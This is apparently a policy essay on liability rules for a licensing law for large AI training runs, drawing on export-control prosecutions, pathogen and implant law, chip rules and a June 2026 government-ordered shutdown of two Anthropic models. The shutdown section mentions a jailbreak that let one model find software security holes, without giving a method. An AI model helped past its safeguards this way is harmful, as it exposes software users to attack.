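US export controls divide civil and criminal liability in the way a licensing law for AI training might. They require a license to send certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries and buyers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty without proving any mental state, up to about $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction requires willfulness and carries up to 20 years in prison.

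A 2023 civil case shows how strict liability applies to a company that misreads a rule. In 2020 the Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. The restrictions covered foreign-made goods produced with certain American equipment. Two of the three companies that made hard drives stopped supplying Huawei. The third, Seagate, announced that it would continue, and sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives in just over a year. According to the department, Seagate had looked only at the last stage of its manufacturing process when it should have considered all of it. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal, but it agreed to pay $300 million.

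A developer that left reinforcement learning out of its compute total because it misread the counting rule would be in much the same position as Seagate. The department estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its profit from the sales. A penalty of twice the profit deters a company that cares only about money if it thinks the chance of paying is above 50%. Seagate had announced its plans publicly, so the department discovered them easily, but a company that kept quiet might expect a much lower chance of having to pay.

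Criminal cases have depended on evidence of concealment. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, would plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university that was on a list of restricted buyers because of its work on supercomputers. Soon after the university was listed, a sales manager in China told colleagues to use another name for it in English because the subject was too sensitive. Employees there also hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff.

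The Cadence case also bears on whose knowledge counts, because the company was guilty through some of its employees even though others had tried to enforce the rules. A willfulness requirement therefore doesn't protect a large company from liability for what a dishonest team does.

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 AI chips, using false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The owner faced up to ten years in prison.

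Concealment can help prove willfulness, as it did in the *Bryan* gun case. A willfulness requirement works less well against a violator who hides nothing and claims to have misunderstood the rule, or one who avoids putting anything in writing. Strict civil liability covers both cases.

These prosecutions show that discovery can be slow. The illegal exports to the Chinese university lasted from 2015 to 2021, and the guilty plea came four years after they ended. Hao Global's shipments lasted about seven months. A 16,000-chip cluster can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six months, so even an investigation as quick as the one into Hao Global could end after the model had been trained. The prosecutions can't show how likely a violator is to be caught, because smugglers who were never caught don't appear in the court records.

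## Evidence on whether legal risk discourages lawful research

Opponents of strict liability predict that laboratories that fear prosecution will do less research, because they may have no other way to lower their risk. A paper mill that fears a fine, by contrast, can cut its waste and keep making paper. American microbiologists have worked under the threat of prosecution since 2001, when Congress made it a crime to hold dangerous pathogens without a good reason.

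### Pathogen research after the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law forbade him to have them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) recounts that Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register before shipping or receiving officially listed pathogens. In 2001, anthrax spores sent by mail killed five people. The PATRIOT Act of that year set a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who "knowingly possesses" a biological agent not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. A 2002 law required every laboratory holding a listed pathogen to register and everyone with access to pass a background check.

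The American experience can show how scientists respond to a mixture of prison penalties, registration and security rules, but not what strict liability does, because the new crime had a knowledge requirement.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman (2010) compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a pneumonia-causing bacterium that is not on the list, for comparison. They left out papers that the laws could not affect, such as review articles. The number of papers on the two regulated pathogens rose markedly after 2002, but so did funding, and Morse reports that the number of papers per million dollars fell.

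| Organism | Regulated? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If research on the regulated pathogens would otherwise have followed the same trend as *Klebsiella* research, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive as they would have been, and Ebola papers about 1.5 times. Fear of prosecution probably does not explain most of this increase, because anthrax and Ebola researchers faced the same criminal law and fear alone should have affected them about equally.

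Factors other than legal risk fit the evidence better. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with listed pathogens said they had used research money for required security upgrades. A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that researchers' main complaints were money, time, paperwork, counting samples and barriers to working with foreigners. Morse, who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design the original rules, adds that Dias and colleagues did not account for the type of research or for the rising cost of animal experiments. A sudden increase in funding can also temporarily lower output per dollar, because new laboratories take years to build and staff.

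CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), a university summary of the study, reports no mass exodus of scientists, although at least two well-known researchers announced that they would give up work on listed pathogens. After allowing for funding, Dias and colleagues found that new scientists had entered research on the live pathogens, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Many of the newcomers soon left, but some may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees, so the higher turnover isn't clear evidence that the law drove people out.

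The results for foreign collaboration are also hard to explain by fear of prison. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common in Ebola research but less common in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the risk of prosecution should have been lowest. Restrictions on sending organisms abroad slowed collaboration, but Dias and colleagues did not determine how much of the difficulty came from export licenses.

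Morse cites a later survey in which 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. This fear persisted even though the mental-state requirement meant that a scientist who didn't know a freezer held anthrax would not be guilty of knowingly possessing it. The respondents may have been worried about the registration rules or losing access to the pathogens, rather than prison.

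A case at the University of Connecticut shows another limit of a knowledge rule. Tomas Foral, a graduate student, kept frozen tissue samples contaminated with anthrax after he was told to clear out a freezer. He said he thought he was supposed to keep what he could use and destroy the rest. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that prosecutors charged him with "unjustified possession of a select agent", the official term for a listed pathogen. The dean of his college, who had an interest in defending a student, said that graduate students learn to keep such specimens. The dispute was over whether Foral's reason for keeping the samples was good enough, and a knowledge requirement doesn't protect a researcher whose reason is found inadequate. A developer would face the same difficulty if an AI law made guilt depend on whether a training run was "justified", whereas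 a numerical compute threshold would at least avoid that question.

Laboratories continued to report problems under these rules, sending the government 88 reports of lost pathogens between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed only one loss. Most of the other reports presumably came from mistakes in counting or record-keeping, which are the closest equivalent here to miscounting a training run. Scientists might have been less willing to send those reports if an innocent loss had been a crime, but we can't test that with these data.

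Large AI developers probably wouldn't face similar cost increases. A small anthrax group had to pay for locks, alarms and inventories out of a research grant, while even the heavy accounting effort described earlier would add only 2% to the cost of a $200 million training run. A university group that fine-tunes large models is more like the anthrax group because it has a small budget and no compliance staff.

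### When suppliers of medical implants withdrew

The pathogen laws changed criminal penalties, paperwork and security all at once. A legal shock to the medical implant industry around 1990 makes it much easier to separate the effect of legal risk from that of paperwork, although the risk was of lawsuits rather than prison.

Chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to makers of heart valves, replacement joints and other implants, and had warned them that suppliers were not responsible for testing whether an implant was safe. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its products. Patients could no longer collect from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had plenty of money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Several suppliers then stopped selling to all implant makers, including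 those whose devices had drawn no complaints.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used US patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 to measure the effect on research. They compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had failed and could distort the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before then, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew.

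Implant patenting might also have fallen because patients lost confidence in implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. To check, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold to the same customers and faced the same courts but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Implant patenting by American companies fell significantly relative to patenting by foreign companies. Government approvals of new devices also showed a relative decline, so the companies had not merely stopped filing patents.

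DuPont and the other suppliers continued to patent polymers at about the same rate. Implants were a small part of their business, so they could give up those customers at little loss. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from this liability unless they took part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the harm from any injuries that the withdrawal prevented.

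This is strong evidence that legal risk can stop lawful research. It doesn't isolate the effect of strict liability, because the legal standard stayed the same in 1990 while suppliers became more afraid of expensive lawsuits. They might have feared those lawsuits under a negligence rule too.

The study is most useful for deciding whether an AI licensing law should also punish cloud companies that rent out chips. Suppose a cloud company would earn a profit of $40 million from a customer's run of 10^26 FLOP, but faces an expected sanction of $1 billion if the run crosses the threshold without a license. It would refuse any customer it thought had more than a 4% chance of crossing. Because it can't see the customer's utilization, it might turn away a developer with excellent records whose run is close to the threshold. If a smaller run earned it only $4 million and the sanction were the same,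 the limit would be 0.4%. A rule modeled on the 1998 exemption could reduce this problem by holding a cloud company responsible only if it helps to run the training or knows that the customer is breaking the law.

A newer study suggests that companies can respond to lawsuits without doing less research. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading medical device companies. When patients sued over one type of device, both the companies they sued and others selling that type became less likely to introduce new products. They found no such decline for other types of device, and no slowdown in patenting. Product liability arises only when a company sells something, so a cautious company can continue its research and delay the sale. A law against unlicensed training would apply to the research itself, so a developer would find it harder to continue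 its research while avoiding liability.

### Moderate and very high liability

Legal risk can also increase research, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to develop safer products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) tested whether liability encouraged or discouraged innovation among American manufacturers. At low to moderate expected liability costs, companies with higher costs introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. Liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by an estimated 15% at a company with average liability costs.

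Viscusi and Moore compared large companies in the 1980s, measuring liability by what each company spent on insurance. A company that makes complicated machines may spend more than others on both research and insurance, even if neither causes the other. A 2017 study that Galasso and Luo summarize gives some support to a causal effect. It found that patenting of medical devices fell when American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, presumably because doctors who were less afraid of lawsuits had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

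For a compute threshold, the equivalent of a safer product is probably better software for tracking compute. A moderate fine might lead developers to build it, while an extreme penalty might lead them to abandon projects near the threshold. This agrees with the economic models, in which a larger penalty widens the safety margin, but the manufacturing data can't show how large an AI penalty would have to be before the harmful effect outweighed the beneficial one. They also can't show how prison compares with fines, because they record only insured costs.

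### The shutdown of two AI models in June 2026

Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to them, in the United States or abroad. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

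Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched off both models for everyone that evening, including the Americans it could still lawfully serve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 find security holes in software. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same holes. On June 18 four members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, asked the Commerce Department what criteria it had used. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked how other developers could tell whether their models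 might face similar restrictions.

By June 27 the department had allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 American institutions were approved to use it, according to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

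Lawful users lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from the users covered by the order. The economic models predict this behavior when a company faces a severe penalty and can't measure the fact its liability depends on. The return of Mythos 5 to approved institutions supports that reading, since checking 100 institutions is much easier than checking hundreds of millions of people. A developer can usually count its computing operations, so a compute threshold should cause less blanket caution, at least if the law gives developers more than 90 minutes to respond.

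Anthropic would have had reason to shut the models down under any of the five mental-state rules, so the episode doesn't show that strict liability caused the caution. The U.S. Code makes only willful export violations a crime, but Anthropic had so many users that it could be practically certain some were foreign nationals, and it had a letter saying that serving them was illegal. If it had left the models on, it would probably have been guilty under all five rules.

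Civil penalties of up to about $300,000 per violation could have been enough by themselves. If each foreign user had counted as a separate violation, which is not certain, a million users could have cost Anthropic about $300 billion.

Anthropic also had reasons to comply that had little to do with the penalties. It had recently filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and a long fight with the government could have deterred investors. Spencer Fane notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request. A large developer may therefore hold back even when it faces no charge.

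Most people who commented on the shutdown had something to gain or lose. Anthropic said that the standard behind the order would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to the whole industry. The government never did that, so the prediction is untested. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter against the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Many of them presumably wanted to use the models. Spencer Fane, which sells advice on dealing with regulators, wrote that directives backed by criminal penalties make a supposedly voluntary system coercive.

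Maldonado, writing for a think tank, warned that companies may become less open about weaknesses in their models if the government responds with recalls. This resembles the argument that liability discourages companies from collecting evidence against themselves, but it is a prediction, and Maldonado gives no example of a company becoming less open. On the other side, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose agency issued the letter, told Congress that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" to limit how models spread. According to S&P Global (2026), he had been asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily.

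None of these statements describes a developer shrinking or canceling a training run for fear of prosecution, and no developer seems to have said publicly that it has done so.

### Whether developers stay below existing thresholds

If legal thresholds discourage large training runs, unusually many models should fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and unusually few just above. Economists look for the same pattern in tax records, where people report incomes slightly below the point where a higher rate begins. No published study seems to have tested for this pattern in AI.

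Many developers have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, reported more than 30 models above it in May 2026, citing data from Epoch AI. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, had forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The threshold therefore probably doesn't stop most developers who can afford to cross it. These figures don't show how many others stayed below because of the law, since nobody knows how many models would have crossed without it.

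A moderate cluster of models just below the threshold would also be hard to detect. If 60 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about a third of a 10^25 FLOP threshold to three times it, about three would fall between 90% and 100% of the threshold by chance, and two or three would fall within 10% above it. If every developer in the upper group had cut its training run to stay legal, the lower group would grow to five or six. Outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough to reveal this change, so a researcher would need the developers' own totals.

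The European law gives developers only a weak reason to keep training runs just below 10^25 FLOP, since crossing that threshold brings extra duties but doesn't require a license. Most companies that can pay $20 million for a training run can probably afford to comply. A lack of clustering just below the threshold would therefore be little evidence of how developers would respond to a law that carried prison sentences.

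Some advisers recommend a safety margin. HumanXAI (2026), a website with guidance for companies that fine-tune existing models, tells readers to "set a hard limit below the regulatory threshold". It lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the €15 million or 3% that the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models. A company that believed the higher figure might choose too wide a margin, but the website offers no evidence that anyone has followed its advice.

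Even if researchers found many models below a compute threshold, the law might not be the reason. Training costs rise roughly in line with compute, so a developer with a $15 million budget will stay below 10^25 FLOP whatever the rules are. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, wrote in 2025 that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek would probably lead others to look for ways to cut costs by using less compute. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, argued that new techniques could quickly make training compute a poor guide to a model's risk. For example, a developer might train a smaller model and use more compute for each answer after release, which doesn't count toward the training total.

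Lower budgets and better methods should reduce the size of training runs gradually, with no sudden gap at a round number. A response to the law should create a shortage of training runs just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold that was not there before the law took effect, and the shortage should move if the legislature moves the threshold. The Commission could look for this shortage in the compute estimates that providers have to document, if it also collected estimates from developers whose runs fall slightly below the threshold.

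## Evidence on moving AI training to other countries

A developer that fears prosecution at home can consider training the same model in a country with no licensing law. Moving pays when:

profit abroad − cost of moving − expected sanction abroad > profit at home − expected sanction at home − cost of compliance

The expected sanction abroad includes any penalty the home country can still impose after the developer leaves. A developer can also drop the project, so it will move only if the left side is above zero.

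### When moving pays

Suppose a near-threshold laboratory has a standard error of 10% and a run worth $50 million at the full threshold. Under a knowledge rule, it would gain little by moving abroad. Under strict liability with an expected sanction of $1 billion, its safety margin would cost about $13 million. It could reduce that to $9 million by paying for better accounting, or to $5 million by buying a license.

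Changing from a knowledge rule to strict liability would therefore make this laboratory leave only if moving cost less than $5 million, or less than $9 million if it cannot get a license. Both sums are small next to its $200 million chip bill. If foreign data centers charged $3.15 per chip-hour instead of the $3 it pays at home, the extra $10 million would be enough to keep the laboratory from moving.

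The threat of prison could make moving abroad much more attractive. If no license is available and the executives refuse to approve any run near the threshold, the laboratory must either move or give up the project, and it would pay up to $50 million to move.

A deliberate violator responds mainly to the chance of being detected. Suppose one would gain $1 billion from an unlicensed run, faces a $2 billion penalty at home, and can move for $100 million to a country where it can't be sanctioned. The table uses the earlier invented figures for attribution and proof and varies the chance that the home authorities discover the run.

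| Chance of discovery at home | Expected sanction, strict liability | Expected sanction, knowledge | What the violator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.3 billion | $720 million | Moves under either rule |
| 10% | $162 million | $90 million | Moves under strict liability, trains secretly at home under knowledge |
| 5% | $81 million | $45 million | Trains secretly at home under either rule |

The mental-state rule changes the violator's choice only in the middle row. Better detection at home doesn't stop this violator either, because it moves abroad. To stop it, the expected sanction abroad would have to exceed $900 million. A developer with that much at stake would buy a $5 million license if it could, so the developers facing this choice are mostly those that officials have refused a license or, during a pause, all developers.

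### Chinese developers and foreign data centers

Chinese companies have moved a good deal of AI training abroad, but to get chips rather than to escape a criminal law. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and in April 2025 the US government moved to restrict the H20, which Nvidia sold only there. By November, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Two people with direct knowledge said offshore training had increased steadily since April. The companies typically leased data centers from non-Chinese owners, which US rules allowed at the time.

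*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Norway, where ByteDance rented the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. At 40% utilization, 2,000 B200s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months, although ByteDance may have used them for something else.

Most Chinese computing has stayed in China. Bianews' *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026) gives estimates from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. The firm expects the largest Chinese technology companies' foreign leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts, while data centers in China already exceed 24 gigawatts. These totals cover every kind of computing, and some of the foreign capacity serves foreign customers, so they only roughly indicate how much training has moved.

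DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its models in China. The Irish Times reports that it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the US bans and was working closely with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Data rules also kept other training in China. Companies may not send private data out of the country, so they have to customize models there when a Chinese client wants its own records used.

The Chinese case shows that large developers can shift training within months when they have a strong enough reason. But it is little evidence on whether a stricter mental-state rule would be a strong enough reason, because a shortage of good chips is a far stronger reason to move than a safety margin worth $13 million. An American developer would also be leaving the country with the most data centers, rather than moving to where the chips are.

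Developers may also move before a law takes effect. On November 12, 2026, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported that Chinese companies were contacting foreign data centers to reserve capacity because they expected Washington to restrict it. The US government issued such a rule four days later. A legislature that debated an AI licensing crime for a year would give developers a year to make similar arrangements.

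### A court case that turned on the place of training

An English case shows how a copyright claim over AI training can fail when the law covers only training inside the country. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI for copying millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty dropped that claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The law firm William Fry explains that the training ran on a cluster of Amazon's cloud computers outside the country.

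Getty also argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported, because making its weights in Britain would have broken the law. The judge rejected this argument, but Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025.

Nothing in the case suggests that Stability chose a foreign cluster to avoid British law. But an AI licensing law that covered only training "in" a country could fail in the same way, since engineers in London can control chips on another continent. The drafter has to specify whether training happens where the chips are, where the staff are, or where the company has its headquarters. If a court had no jurisdiction over the training, the developer's knowledge would make no difference.

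### How quickly Bitcoin mining left China

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. Their combined speed, called the hashrate, is public, so researchers can use it to measure how an entire computing industry responded to a ban. China had 75.53% of the world's mining in September 2019. Its share was already falling sharply before the government cracked down in June 2021 (Rauchs 2021), so the ban did not cause the whole decline.

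The crackdown still had an immediate effect. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the crackdown, and that declared mining in mainland China dropped to effectively zero. It stayed there in July and August. In September, declared mining jumped back to 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second, according to the news site Forkast.

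Within seven months, China had regained more than half of its pre-ban share of the world's Bitcoin hashrate, even though its ban on mining was still in force. By January 2022 it had 21.1%, second only to the United States at 37.8%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the recovery to covert mining.

Some of those miners probably never stopped. Based on the data, miners appear to have hidden behind foreign internet proxies until they thought it was safe to stop, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. The measured fall to zero therefore overstates how much mining left or shut down, and the measured recovery may partly reflect miners who stopped hiding.

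Miners responded to the ban in both of the ways listed in the violator table. Some moved abroad, and others kept mining secretly at home, presumably because they thought the authorities would not find them. Mining is easier to move or hide than AI training. A miner can ship machines to wherever power is cheap, and a few machines in a shed can mine on their own, but a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The mining figures are therefore better treated as an upper limit on how quickly AI training could move abroad.

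### Factories and stem-cell scientists

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules send factories abroad. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews this research. It finds small but statistically significant short-run effects on trade, jobs and plant location, concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers mattered much more.

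One of the larger estimates comes from *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2010), which followed American multinationals after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act. The law led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They expanded abroad without abandoning their American plants, and they did not favor poor countries. The study measures the effect of a whole set of pollution rules, so it can't isolate the effect of the liability standard. If complying with an entire environmental law moves so little production, changing the mental state required for one offense should usually move less, unless the rule is so harsh that executives stop the work at home altogether.

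Scientists can move more easily than factories. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in California, moved to Cambridge, England, that year. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, found that American groups' share of papers in the field fell from about a third in 2002 to a quarter in 2004. The share could have fallen without anyone moving, because research in other countries was growing. Aaron Levine, a public policy researcher, later surveyed American stem-cell scientists and found that many preferred to work in states with permissive policies. But people can state a preference without acting on it, and these scientists faced a loss of grants, not prison.

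Under Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002, scientists faced up to three years in prison for importing or using embryonic stem cells without approval, and all lines created after January 1, 2002 were banned. German scientists feared that they could also be prosecuted for helping colleagues abroad who worked with newer lines. In 2008 the German parliament moved the cutoff date to May 2007 and made clear that the penalties applied only to work in Germany. The earlier uncertainty about the law's reach may have kept some research from moving abroad, but it also discouraged lawful collaboration. An AI law that covers citizens abroad could likewise discourage engineers from lawfully advising a foreign laboratory when they don't know how large its training run is, and strict liability would make that problem worse.

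### What holds training in place

Finding enough power and space abroad would be harder for the largest developers than for the near-threshold laboratory. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American data-center capacity at 56 gigawatts, about half of the total it tracks. Asia outside China has about 15 gigawatts, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14, and Latin America has about 2. The laboratory's 16,000 chips need only about 21 megawatts, which it could probably find in any of these regions. A company that wanted a gigawatt would need about a fifteenth of the capacity in Asia outside China, and most of that capacity presumably has tenants already.

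Access to chips depends on American export rules. Under the rule of November 2026, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports. An American developer could therefore move to Malaysia more easily than a Chinese one, but the US government would learn about the chips. This would help it discover violations, and discovery was the most important factor in deterring deliberate violators.

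Staff are harder to move than computing. A developer can rent chips abroad and leave its engineers at home, but the engineers remain within reach of prosecutors, and a legislature could make it a crime to direct an unlicensed run from inside the country. To escape such a law, the people who run the project would have to leave too. If 100 of them each needed $250,000 to relocate, the move would cost $25 million, well above the $13 million that strict liability costs the near-threshold laboratory. Executives who expected arrest on their return might ask for much more.

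Security is another reason for developers to stay. Training in a rented building abroad gives the landlord, the local staff and perhaps the local government a better chance to steal the model's weights. Developers that leave also still need customers, many of whom live in the country they left.

### Rules that follow the developer

A country can apply its criminal law to its own citizens and companies wherever they act, as the US already does for foreign bribery and biological weapons. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so Congress would need to specify that an AI licensing law covers Americans who train AI models abroad.

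The November 2026 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers companies headquartered in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a license when it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to such a company. Owning a subsidiary in Singapore no longer helps a company avoid this restriction, because the rule applies based on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered.

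Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means above 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the limit. A cluster of that size could complete a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP in a year. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading a run over several of them.

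The rule takes the supplier's mental state into account, which makes it a useful model for how a licensing law could treat cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, so that a data center can't benefit from not asking. US export regulations also define knowledge of a fact to include awareness that the fact is highly probable, and allow knowledge to be inferred from willful avoidance of the facts.

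Early reports suggest that the rule quickly affected suppliers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans on hold. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the same firm's work, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business was delayed or canceled within about two weeks. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may bring training back to China, but it is too early to know whether they will.

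Responses varied. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reported that Nscale, a British cloud company, had agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies while it faced review under the rule. One deal involved about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven months. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get a license. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

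Until this rule, the government's power over rented computing was in doubt. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, explained in August that the export-control agency's powers developed around the movement of physical goods. A country that doesn't control the chips would have even less power over a foreign data center, so few governments could copy this approach on their own.

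### Rules that follow the model

A country can instead regulate what developers sell within its borders. The EU AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based or trained the model. A developer that moves its training from Paris to Singapore keeps the same duties unless it also stops selling in Europe.

A licensing law could similarly forbid the sale of models trained without a license. If half of the near-threshold laboratory's $50 million comes from customers at home, losing them costs $25 million, again more than it could save by escaping strict liability. The threat works best in a large market. It is weaker against a developer that releases its weights for free or wants a powerful model only for its own use. A sales ban also applies only after the model has been trained without the official review that was supposed to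 come first.

Export controls can apply to trained models as well as chips. The data-center director Gary Wojtaszek told Asia Times that US controls restricted chip shipments but not the movement of data or trained models, which left Chinese companies free to train abroad and deploy at home. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 went further by requiring a license before any foreign national could use them. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, called the grounds for such a worldwide requirement unprecedented and noted that a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn it. Rules this broad may be hard to defend in court.

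### What an international agreement has to align

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, according to Sanders and Casar. An international agreement would remove much of the reason to move training abroad, but the parties might disagree about strict liability because many countries are reluctant to imprison people who were not at fault.

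A difference in mental-state rules is worth at most $13 million to the near-threshold laboratory, and only $5 million where licenses are easy to get. Differences in how countries count compute can matter as much. If one country leaves out synthetic data that would add 25% to a developer's total, the developer can use a quarter more compute there without a license. At the earlier value of $500,000 per percentage point, that is worth $12.5 million. An agreement on one counting method and one threshold would remove that advantage even if the countries kept different mental-state rules.

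A deliberate violator cares more about whether the other country enforces its law at all. Suppose the violator with $1 billion to gain moves, for $100 million, to a country with a knowledge rule, the same $2 billion penalty and an 80% chance of discovery. Its expected sanction there is $720 million, so it gains $180 million after paying to move, while strict liability at home would have deterred it. The second country could also deter it with a penalty above $2.5 billion, but no penalty will work if that country never looks for violations. The agreement must therefore ensure a high enough expected sanction in every country, though each party can reach that level with a different mix of proof, inspection and punishment.

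The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, takes roughly this approach. Each party must make the banned activities a crime, including when its nationals commit them abroad. The treaty leaves the mental state to national law but gives international inspectors access to declared facilities. An AI agreement could set a similar minimum by requiring every party to punish knowing violations, while letting countries adopt stricter rules.

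Extradition is one reason to align countries' rules more closely. Most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. If one country punishes honest miscounts and another punishes only knowing violations, the second could refuse to hand over an engineer who crossed the threshold by mistake. It could not refuse on that ground to hand over a developer who knowingly trained without a license, since that would be a crime in both countries.

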